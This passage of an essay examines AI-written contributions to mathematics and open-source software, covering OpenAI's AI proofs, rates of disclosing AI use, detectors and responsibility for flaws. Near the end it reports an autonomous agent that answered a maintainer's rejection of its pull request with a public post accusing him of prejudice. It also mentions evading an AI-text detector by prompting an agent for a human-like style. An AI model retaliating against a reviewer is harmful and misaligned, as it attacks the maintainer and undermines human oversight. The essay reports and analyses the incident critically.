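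- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, because they should be willing to stand behind their work.
- Submissions are public, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must record a 20–30 minute video explaining the paper.

The video tests whether the authors understand their proof. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks them to explain the main ideas behind the proof, the technical difficulties and how they overcame them. AI may help with the slides, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk. Authors can't use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. If no video arrives, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn.

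This is a better test than asking who wrote the text, because people can use AI heavily and still master the argument, or type every word of a proof they don't understand. But it isn't a strict test. An author could read out a script that a model wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording with a question. Only one author needs to speak, so the others may understand very little. Even an author who understands the argument thoroughly can miss a wrong sign in it.

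The committee also seems undecided about how much the video should count. It describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation, yet the instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which is understandable because STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, and watching a 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours.

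That total is about twice the 800 or so submissions of each of the two previous years, and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. If three committee members read each paper, the average member would have about 50 to read. The limit of five may have kept the number lower, but it doesn't restrict new authors who send one paper each. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026), in *FOCS community survey*, ask the community of FOCS, another major theory conference, whether choosing the best papers should remain a priority, or whether the conference should put more weight on sharing results and introducing young researchers to the field.

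### What OpenAI's advisers asked for

None of these rules was written for a company that releases hundreds of papers at once. Mathematicians were already uneasy about AI companies' secrecy. Jim Portegies, who took part in the workshop behind the Leiden Declaration, told Scientific American that Google DeepMind published the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that solved competition problems, more than a year after announcing it. The declaration also warned policymakers, "Don't believe the hype", as The Next Web reports.

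In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists issued a sharper declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had consulted less widely than the Leiden group but thought the matter too urgent to wait. OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board. AGMAI says the mathematicians chose to form it as an independent group instead. Its members take no payment, and Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

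AGMAI's recommendations of 29 September drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group began by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Since companies were doing so anyway, it also set out how they should release the results. A mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company has extra duties. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice for its October release, but the company followed only some of it.

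| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
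| Search the literature for related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |

The last row matters most to anyone checking for errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist, read the papers closest to her field and found baffling constructions, vague steps and puzzling citations, according to 金融界. AGMAI had asked companies to fix such problems before release because their own models could do much of that work.

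### A beginning or a display of power?

Constantin reports that AGMAI's members described the October release as "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. They warned that private models could create a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. By their standards, a correct proof is only part of a result, because mathematicians still have to understand it, connect it to earlier work and find uses for it.

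The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group of professional mathematicians, rejected the release altogether. Its *Statements* (2026) calls the publication of over 700 files "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accuses the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central request. More than a thousand mathematicians in the association have pledged not to work for AI companies and to avoid using their models, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, an article on the French site Developpez. Tao hosted AHM's statement (2026) as a guest post on his blog, which gave it a large audience but doesn't show that he agrees with all of it.

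The association's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" drew mockery. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, imagines G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of unexpected formulas. Aaronson points out that the association speaks only for its members, though he too wants researchers to press AI companies to behave better. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

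Aaronson and Juhász are more convincing on whether the results are worth having, but the complaint makes more sense if it is about who has to check them. A maintainer can close an unwanted pull request, but a mathematician who has spent years on a problem can't sensibly ignore a public claim to have solved it, and may have to read a badly written paper to find out whether the claim is true.

### Does a proof need an author who understands it?

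Mathematicians have traditionally expected an author to understand the paper, because a reader who gets stuck needs someone to ask. The strictest version of this rule requires an author to understand every step. Even human collaborations don't always meet that standard, since specialists often rely on each other for parts of a joint paper. STOC asks only for one author who can explain the main ideas.

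A formal proof weakens the case for requiring such an author. If Lean has accepted the proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim, readers can believe the theorem without trusting anyone's understanding of it, but they lose the explanation. In a Lean Zulip discussion (2025), Tao separated the proof itself from the understanding that people used to gain by producing it. He interpreted a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl as a way to ensure that AI-written contributions still provide both. Aaronson expects that if people understood the ideas in all of OpenAI's October results, they could use them to do new things, some of practical value.

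OpenAI has offered a third arrangement, in which the company takes responsibility for a proof and the model gets the credit. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, who summarized the company's position as "we take all responsibility and no credit" and called it "extremely political". The blog refers readers to the authorship criteria of the Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors STOC.

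A company can take responsibility for corrections, and OpenAI withdrew its faulty papers faster than most journals would have. But a company can't explain a lemma at a seminar unless it employs someone who understands it. AGMAI's approach seems the most workable. It lets companies publish proofs that nobody understands, as long as they disclose this and pay for people to learn how the proofs work.

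### Finding everything that relied on a wrong proof

Withdrawing a paper is easier than finding the work that depends on it. When a software library has a bug, other programs' dependency lists show which of them use the faulty version. But a mathematical paper's bibliography doesn't distinguish the theorems the proof needs from those mentioned as background.

Suppose 40 papers cite a theorem that its author later withdraws, and ten of them use it in a proof. Someone has to read all 40 to find those ten. If 40 other papers cite each of the ten, there are up to 400 more to read. If a mathematician finds a correct proof of the original theorem, the ten papers can again rely on it without changes. If the theorem is false, each of the ten needs its own repair, and some may be impossible to fix.

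OpenAI's withdrawal was an easy case because the dependent papers were in the same collection. It would have been harder a year later, with outside researchers building on the result. AGMAI wants papers to have permanent identifiers and a record of every change, which would at least show later authors which version they had relied on. Formal libraries do better because the computer finds the affected results. If someone corrects a false assumption in a Lean theorem, any later proof that doesn't supply the corrected assumption stops compiling.

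### Who pays for the checking?

So far, the burden of checking AI-written mathematics has fallen mostly on the people who check it. The average result in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If a specialist needed a week to check each of the 722 manuscripts, which is a guess, one person would need about 14 years to check them all. The mathematician Bryna Kra, quoted by 金融界, called the results amazing but said that tens of thousands of pages needed careful checking and that the process no longer included peer review.

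AGMAI wants the companies to pay in proportion to the importance and complexity of what they release. It also wants existing non-profit institutions to distribute the money, so that a company can't decide which of its results mathematicians study. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI-produced results, but gave no amount when it announced the release. That money may do little for minor results, where a mistake could go unnoticed until someone needs the theorem.

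## Do contributors disclose AI use, and what does it cost them?

Maintainers, journals and conferences increasingly ask people to disclose AI use, but they usually have to trust the answer. The share of people who disclose ranges from about one in a thousand to nearly two in three, depending on the field and on how directly someone asks. People who expect to be treated worse if they disclose have a reason not to, and experiments suggest that they are sometimes right.

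### Pull requests and bug reports

Raskin and colleagues looked for any mention of AI use in 1,779 of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Submitters disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of these requests, and disclosed it only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. They did not disclose it in the remaining 84.5%.

These figures don't show how often contributors disclose AI use, because disclosure affects which requests maintainers flag. If a project bans AI, a maintainer may flag a request because the submitter was honest. Elsewhere, someone who discloses AI use and explains how they tested the code may never get the label. Some submitters may also have had nothing to disclose, since the label is a maintainer's judgement, and a few protested that they hadn't used AI. The 1.6% also doesn't show how people respond when asked directly, because the researchers counted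 the admissions but not how often maintainers asked.

curl did put a direct question to everyone who reported a vulnerability. Brockmeier reports Stenberg's account of the submission form on which reporters had to declare whether they had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. This is one maintainer's recollection, but curl's bounty and its bans gave reporters good reason to lie.

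In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) counted AI disclosures in ordinary pull requests from January to September 2026. The median share of pull requests with a disclosure was 0.43% across 11 quantum-computing projects and 4.56% across eight other scientific Python projects. All eight of the other projects ask about AI in the template that contributors fill in, but only three of the quantum projects do, which may explain part of the difference.

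The researchers also surveyed people who use or develop quantum software, and 715 of the 917 who answered the question (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. The survey doesn't show how many pull requests AI contributed to, because the tasks included reading papers and some respondents may never have sent a request. But even if AI contributed to only one request in ten, fewer than one in 20 of those AI-assisted requests would have disclosed it at the median quantum project.

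*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that were labelled as human in a research dataset because they came from people's own accounts. Of these, 334 (5%) contained an explicit sign of AI use, such as a tool's co-author line, which the labelling did not take into account. Ghaleb then deleted such signs and trained a classifier to recognise AI authorship from what remained, mainly the writing style. It rated 693 of the "human" requests as more likely AI than not. Judging by the study's percentages, about 130 of those had carried an explicit sign, so roughly 560 (8.5% of the total) may be cases of undisclosed AI use. Some of these must be false alarms, and the classifier missed about 200 of the 334 requests with explicit signs, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

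### Research papers

Disclosure in journals has been rarer still. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (about 0.1%) that disclosed AI use. In a wider sample of 5,114 journals, 70% had adopted an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. Use of AI writing tools grew in journals with and without policies, with no significant difference between the two groups.

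The rate has since risen, at least where publishers ask prominently. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, found that 1.1% of engineering articles disclosed AI use in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most of these disclosures were in articles published by Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let authors answer in a checklist.

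Many of these statements give readers little reason to check anything in particular. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mention polishing the text, one of the uses that the 109 computer scientists in the researchers' survey thought least needed disclosing. Of those surveyed, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It said that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves, and an AI-text detector classified it as AI-written. Authors who copy a statement like this comply with the policy, but readers learn almost nothing about how they used AI.

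Nobody seems to have measured disclosure of AI use in mathematics papers. STOC suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, which would at least make a missing disclosure easier to notice.

### Does admitting AI use cost anything?

The best-known experiments are in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. Clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%, for example, and investors' trust in an advertiser by 18%. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and different wordings didn't prevent it. But the University of Arizona also reports that trust appeared to fall even further when people kept quiet about using AI and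 someone else exposed them.

Software engineers may react differently. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. The overall penalty was 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary between people. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The penalty was 0.46 among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves and 0.02, practically nothing, among those who had.

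Butler and colleagues then tested reviewers who were used to AI. They asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each piece, they randomly described the author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.07 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one Gai and colleagues found. The junior label did lower ratings of both the author and the code.

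Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code, so the result may not hold for open-source maintainers who dislike AI or are tired of slop. Some engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of the commit message. Written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 reviews of unlabelled code. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

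The engineers left no more comments on code labelled as AI-assisted than on other code. If reviewers treat both the same way, the label doesn't harm contributors, but it doesn't help reviewers find flaws either.

In open source, labelling AI use seems to attract slightly more attention. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) studied 14,300 commits, mostly ones that mentioned AI. Commits that explicitly credited a tool drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, with no sign of hostility. The study was observational, and developers may be more likely to credit a tool when it wrote more of the code, which would attract questions anyway. But maintainers such as Kroah-Hartman want labels to prompt roughly this kind of extra questioning.

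Disclosure can even increase trust. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment with research abstracts in which it did. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about whether AI had written the text, and a disclosure ended the speculation. Readers rated abstracts written by people and edited by a model highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust.

These studies measure opinions, but a project's rules can penalize a contributor far more heavily, as Mypy's do for newcomers who admit heavy AI use. No experiment seems to have tested whether an AI label changes how maintainers judge real pull requests or how referees judge proofs.

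### When does honesty pay?

The numbers in this example are invented. A contributor has used AI on a pull request to a project that requires disclosure. If they conceal it successfully, they have a 60% chance of getting the request merged. If they disclose it, the chance is 45%. If they conceal it and the maintainers find out, the maintainers close the request and may also ban them, which costs them *s* merges they would otherwise have had in future. With *q* as the chance of being found out, honesty pays when:

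0.45 > 0.60 × (1 − *q*) − *s* × *q*

That is equivalent to *q* > 0.15 / (0.60 + *s*). The table shows how likely being found out must be for contributors to do better by disclosing, at three merge rates after disclosure.

| Chance of a merge after disclosure | No ban, or a disposable account (*s* = 0) | Ban costs two merges | Ban costs five merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no penalty) | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |
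| 45% (moderate penalty) | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 10% (near-certain rejection) | 83% | 19% | 9% |

Established contributors have a lot to lose from a ban, so even a small risk of being caught makes it worthwhile to disclose AI use. Someone with a disposable account risks only the current request. If disclosure carries a moderate penalty, they will conceal AI use unless maintainers catch at least a quarter of concealed cases. If disclosure means near-certain rejection, they will almost always conceal it. So the people whose work most needs a warning have the least reason to give one, which fits what Kicinski noticed among inexperienced kernel developers.

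Removing the penalty for disclosing AI use works better than increasing the sanction for hiding it, because it also affects people who have nothing to lose from a sanction. Deno's maintainers chose this approach when they promised not to penalise AI use. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, many other projects require disclosure but say they don't intend to police tools.

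If maintainers use the information, even a sincere promise can't prevent disclosure from putting some contributors at a disadvantage. Suppose a sound patch has an 80% chance of being merged after either an ordinary or a careful review, while a patch with a hidden flaw has a 60% chance after an ordinary review and a 30% chance after a careful one. Someone who has checked their work properly loses nothing by asking for the careful review, but someone who rightly suspects a flaw halves their chances by doing so.

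Deno's maintainers reject pull requests on mere suspicion of hidden AI use, which may lead some contributors to claim AI use falsely. Someone who wrote every line by hand may still arouse suspicion, perhaps because their English is unusually polished, and have their request rejected. Since admitting AI use carries no penalty, their safest course is to say they used it. If enough people do this, maintainers can no longer learn much from a disclosure.

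Some people stay silent for other reasons. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers, some of whom didn't disclose AI use because they considered such use appropriate or normal. Others may have private reasons. For instance, disclosing that a model translated a paper also reveals that the author probably isn't a native English speaker, which could bias a reviewer.

### Lines that tools add by default

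Coding tools add many AI disclosures automatically, without the contributor deciding to disclose. In Kraishan's sample, 80.5% of the commits involving Claude explicitly credited the tool, compared with 9.0% of those involving GitHub Copilot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a co-author line naming the model to every commit it helps make, according to a guide on the site VelvetShark that was current on 8 November 2026. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Claude's users are more honest. A user can turn the line off by adding `"attribution": false` to the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* explains that users can configure the tool globally or for a single project, so someone who removes the line to satisfy one project may remove it everywhere.

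*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) noted in January that OpenAI's Codex didn't sign its commits, partly because its users work mainly through pull requests. By March, Codex had a setting for the co-author line. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), a guide by another user, explains how to fill it in or leave it blank. The guide's example turns the line on for automated work and off for experiments.

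In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code caused a dispute by labelling code as AI-assisted when it wasn't. A setting introduced in March could credit Copilot as co-author of AI-generated code, but it was off by default. On 16 April the developers switched it on for everyone, without a release note or notice to users, It's FOSS reports. The editor then credited Copilot with commits it had played no part in, even for people who had disabled the AI features, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. Microsoft stopped this after complaints. Before then, someone who had never used AI could have seemed to break Zig's AI ban or Requests' rule against AI co-author tags.

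Accurate disclosures of AI use can also disappear from a project's history. Maintainers often "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one when they merge it, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that this erases the lines that identify AI tools.

All this makes it risky to judge contributors by whether a label is present, and it also makes statistics on AI use unreliable. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several kinds of evidence to identify 850,157 commits involving Claude Code. Looking only for known bot accounts, as most adoption studies do, would have found 3.3% of them. Searching pull requests instead of commits misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters whose commits reveal the tool, while searching only commits misses almost all Codex users.

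### Can detectors catch undisclosed use?

If people won't disclose AI use and tools record it unreliably, maintainers could run a detector. Ghaleb's detector, one of the better-tested ones for code, scored 0.89 at telling AI pull requests from human ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed cases lower the score. It still scored 0.85 using only the title and description, but only 0.65, not far above guessing, using the code alone.

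The detector thus mostly identifies who wrote the description, while the hidden flaw is in the code. It is likely to miss someone who has an agent write the program but describes it themselves, and to flag someone who writes the program by hand but has a chatbot describe it. Ghaleb notes that contributors could also evade it simply by instructing the agent to write in a plain, human-like style.

A detector with a score of 0.85 could also be wrong about many of the pull requests it flags. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pull requests are AI-written and that the detector judges 85% of each kind correctly. It would flag 17 of the 20 AI-written requests and 12 of the 80 human-written ones, so 12 of its 29 flags would be wrong. Maintainers could reasonably use such a result to decide whom to ask about AI use, but not whom to ban.

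Detectors for prose have similar problems. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in the journal *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, though few authors had disclosed AI use. The detector also flagged up to 2.2% of each month's papers from before AI writing tools became popular, and it flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors did disclose AI use. If it catches 40% of AI-assisted papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others, about 24% of the papers involved AI, and roughly one flagged paper in seven was a false alarm. The 24% estimate assumes that authors who don't disclose AI use rely on it about as heavily as those who do, which nobody has checked.

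In economics, AI-prose detectors and disclosures mostly identify different papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of working papers, found that about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose. Most economists who disclose AI use report using it on their data or code, which leaves no trace in the writing. A mistake in that work could invalidate the results, so a journal that relied on a prose detector would often check the wrong papers.

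Detectors also go out of date. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), a study of student projects in three successive years, used a detector calibrated on ChatGPT's output from 2023. By 2025, AI developers had tuned their models to avoid the patterns it detected, so a lack of detections didn't show that students hadn't used AI.

An honest disclosure can protect its author if a detector wrongly flags their work as breaking the rules. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that the author can then refer to their earlier statement of what AI did and didn't do.

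### When every report involves AI

Disclosing AI use helps a reviewer most when some contributors use it and others don't. That is no longer true at curl, where every recent vulnerability report has involved AI. Stenberg says AI use is usually evident from a report's language and length. If curl still used its old form and everyone answered honestly, every answer would be yes, which wouldn't help the team decide which report to read first. AI use is becoming similarly widespread in much new software. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes coding agents as already ubiquitous in its sample, and Hora and colleagues cite an adoption rate of 76% for new projects in early 2026.

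But contributors still differ in how carefully they check the AI's work, and they can disclose that instead. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey seem to care more about checking than about tools. 62% expected a disclosure to describe human oversight, while fewer than half wanted it to name the model. On a five-point scale, their ratings of how necessary disclosure was rose by about half a point when the author had supervised the AI loosely and fell by almost as much when the author had supervised it closely.

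Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors list the tasks they gave to AI, describe how they checked the results and accept responsibility. Their own paper follows it. They used Claude Code to speed up the program that collected disclosure statements, and they verified all the generated code by hand.

For a curl report, an equivalent statement might read: "I ran the reproducer on version 8.23.0 and it crashed. I haven't checked whether any real program uses this combination of options." The second sentence would have been useful for many of the 36 findings from Anthropic's scanner that turned out to be ordinary bugs, because the team would have known what still needed checking. Although a model could write both sentences without anyone having run anything, the team can test the first in minutes. If the reproducer doesn't crash that version, the team learns more about the reporter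 than it would have from a missing AI label.

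## Who answers for a flaw the submitter did not write?

A contributor who admits which checks they skipped helps the reviewer before a merge. If the change later turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain the code, repair it, take the blame and perhaps pay for the damage. People arguing about responsibility for AI-written code often treat these as one job, but they may fall to different people.

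An AI agent wrote the hypothetical patch that removed duplicate records and left one record missing, and the submitter sent it to a library's maintainer. Suppose the maintainer approved and merged it, and a company built the library into appointment software that it sells to clinics. A patient then drops off the list for a follow-up visit and becomes seriously ill.

### The submitter

Projects that have a written position on responsibility assign it to the submitter. Hora and colleagues found such a clause in 122 of the 281 policies they studied, and the other 159 don't mention the subject. Mastodon, which makes social-network software, calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". At Graal, Oracle's Java compiler project, contributors answer for the whole change, "including any AI-assisted portion". Projects without such a clause probably don't disagree,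 because before AI tools few maintainers needed to write down that people were responsible for the patches they sent.

The rule is easy to defend because the submitter chose the tool, saw what it produced and could have decided not to send it. Maintainers also don't have to argue about which lines a model wrote.

The main objection is that a person can accept responsibility for code they can't explain or help fix. If the submitter of the clinic patch never understood how the program loads its pages, they can apologise to the maintainer but can't help find the missing record. They can pass the maintainer's questions to a chatbot, but the maintainer could have done that without them.

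Maintainers already face this problem during review. Lamb often gets what look like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes. He writes that he can work on AI-generated code himself, and that doing it through a "meat proxy" only adds work. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a maintainer of OpenStreetMap's website compares such a contributor to a stenographer and explains that the model treats every review comment as an order, even one phrased as a question. It changes the code without clarifying what the reviewer meant or justifying the original solution, so each round fixes some things and breaks others.

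If a reviewer of the clinic patch asked "Do we need to remove duplicates here?", a contributor who understood the code might find out why there were any. If the contributor only relayed the question to a model, the model might simply delete the line, and the duplicates would return. Better models may ask more questions, which would shorten the exchange, but the person relaying the messages would be just as unnecessary. De Icaza has also met contributors like this, and says that even an occasional encounter can fill a maintainer with rage. But he points out that they are still human beings whom a maintainer can teach.

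The promise also helps when the person can't fix the code. They have a reason to check before sending, and everyone else knows whom to ask. In February 2026 the news site Ars Technica published quotations that AI had invented and attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* treats this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the site had a reputation to win back. Accountability didn't prevent the error, but it led to a correction within days.

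A promise to take responsibility for a contribution means little from a disposable account. It means more when the project also requires contributors to understand what they submit. At least 61 of the 122 policies with an accountability clause also have a rule on human involvement, usually one that requires this understanding. By contrast, under the Gemini Voyager project's policy, contributors needn't fully understand every line an agent generated. Maintainers can contact a contributor who accepts responsibility on those terms, but the contributor may not be able to help.

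### The maintainer who merged it

De Icaza holds himself partly responsible because he decides what goes into his library, and the people who depend on it trust him to decide well, whether a contributor wrote the patch by hand or generated it with AI. He still wants contributors to understand the problem, test the fix and take part in the review.

He is plainly right about repairs, since the upkeep usually falls to the maintainer whatever the policy. Some contributors do stay to maintain their code. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a thread on the forum of Modular, the company behind the Mojo programming language, a contributor describes adding a new way of computing hashes to Mojo's standard library. He wrote a proposal, waited until the project accepted it and built a prototype. He then sent a series of pull requests from May 2024 to September 2025, and few people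 who prompt an agent for a one-off fix will look after it for that long.

Blame is harder to divide. Unlike the clinic's patient, the maintainer had a say in which contributors the project trusted. Mastodon's word "sole" may settle responsibility between the project and its contributors, but it is no reason for users to excuse a maintainer who merged a patch without reading it. But if maintainers shared the blame for every flaw, they would have good reason to merge only the work of people they already knew.

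It seems fairest to judge maintainers by what they knew and how they reviewed. Both Levin and Rostedt missed the flaw in Levin's kernel patch, but only Levin knew that a model had written the code. A maintainer who approves a request because a bot has approved it has less of an excuse. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the LLVM compiler project, would require human involvement in reviews as well as code. It would bar automated tools from publishing review comments that no human had checked, though a contributor could opt in to a tool that kept a person involved. Without a rule like this, one agent could approve another's patch without any person having read it.

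### Blaming the nearest human

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people attributed to operator error. A control panel light showed the signal sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position, so the operators thought the valve had closed when it was stuck open. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions.

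The idea fits a volunteer submitter only loosely. A pilot has to keep flying the plane even before they understand the fault, but a submitter can spend another week on a patch or never send it. The submitter also chose to use the tool. Blaming them isn't scapegoating if they skip the checks and the patch fails.

It fits better when the person had little control. An engineer may review too quickly because their employer has ordered staff to double their output, as happened at the company in the study of AI-labelled requests. A volunteer maintainer may face hundreds of open requests and not know which ones AI wrote. Blaming either for missing a well-hidden flaw would be unfair and would draw attention away from the people who set the pace or built the tool.

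### The company that made the tool

If a model tends to hide symptoms instead of fixing causes, its maker can correct this for every user. No submitter or maintainer can do that, which is the best argument for giving the maker a share of the responsibility. But the maker doesn't know the project, and some mistakes begin with a vague request. A flaw is also hard to trace to the model's maker without a tag that names the tool.

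AI companies have accepted some responsibility where customers wanted it. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output. They don't seem to have offered anything similar for bugs, and OpenAI's terms of use require customers to check the output themselves before relying on it. Responsibility is simpler to assign when a company submits work under its own name, as OpenAI did with its proofs, because the company is then the submitter.

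### The matplotlib agent

Some projects refuse autonomous agents. This makes sense even if an agent's code is good, because nobody has promised to explain the code and blocking the agent's account may not affect anyone. The maintainers of Plate, a text editor, however, welcome agents. In their policy, which Hora and colleagues quote, they call AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and give agents instructions for answering review comments. They have in effect agreed to take more responsibility for flaws in that code.

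MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, opened a pull request to matplotlib on 10 February 2026. The request replaced one array operation with a faster one. The issue it addressed was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request because the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and the maintainers had set the issue aside for people. The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, which accused him by name of prejudice.

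Shambaugh says matplotlib required a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also spent longer writing up and benchmarking this improvement than he would have needed to make it, so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have rejected the agent's code anyway. But the weakness was in an idea that Shambaugh had proposed, so if they had merged the code, "the submitter answers for everything" would have been a poor description of what went wrong.

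It is less certain whether anyone told the agent to attack him. Shambaugh worked out from its GitHub activity that it ran day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which he considers good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The activity shows that nobody was typing every command, but the operator could have ordered the post with a single message, and Shambaugh acknowledged at the time that this remained unclear.

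The operator later came forward anonymously in a statement quoted in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a copy of Shambaugh's final post. They called the project "a kind of social experiment", had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to The Decoder, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published, and apologised. This account rests on the operator's word alone. *No One to Blame* (2026), which applies 20 diagnostic questions about accountability to OpenClaw, has a similar limit. It marks some conditions "not detected" rather than absent, because public documents may not reveal how people run the system.

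Even if the statement is entirely true, the operator bears a lot of responsibility. Someone who tells an agent to reply without asking has chosen not to know what it will publish. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. OpenClaw's developers also contributed, because its default personality file encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and allowed them to rewrite the file.

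The agent posted a comment defending its operator. It argued that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. It also said that the operator's advice not to argue with maintainers came only after the incident. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. The argument about control is wrong in any case, because an operator can switch the agent off, which is more control than any employer has over an employee.

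Shambaugh had told the agent on the pull request that responsibility rested with whoever deployed it. The agent's website disclosed that an AI was at work, but not who ran it. GitHub's terms have long made the human who sets up an automated account responsible for what it does, but this is of little use to a maintainer who can't identify that person. Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable and agents traceable, and that require platforms to enforce these rules. A ban on agents does less, but it lets a maintainer close the request without reviewing it.

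### The wrong name on the files

In November 2025 Joel Reymont submitted a pull request of more than 13,000 lines to the OCaml programming language project, adding the information a debugger needs to follow a compiled program. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a thread on the OCaml forum, Reymont explains that Claude wrote most of it, ChatGPT reviewed it and OpenAI's Codex finished the last tenth or so. He hadn't written a line, but he said he could follow and reason about the code, and he promised what most accountability clauses require: "Any issues should be addressed to me."

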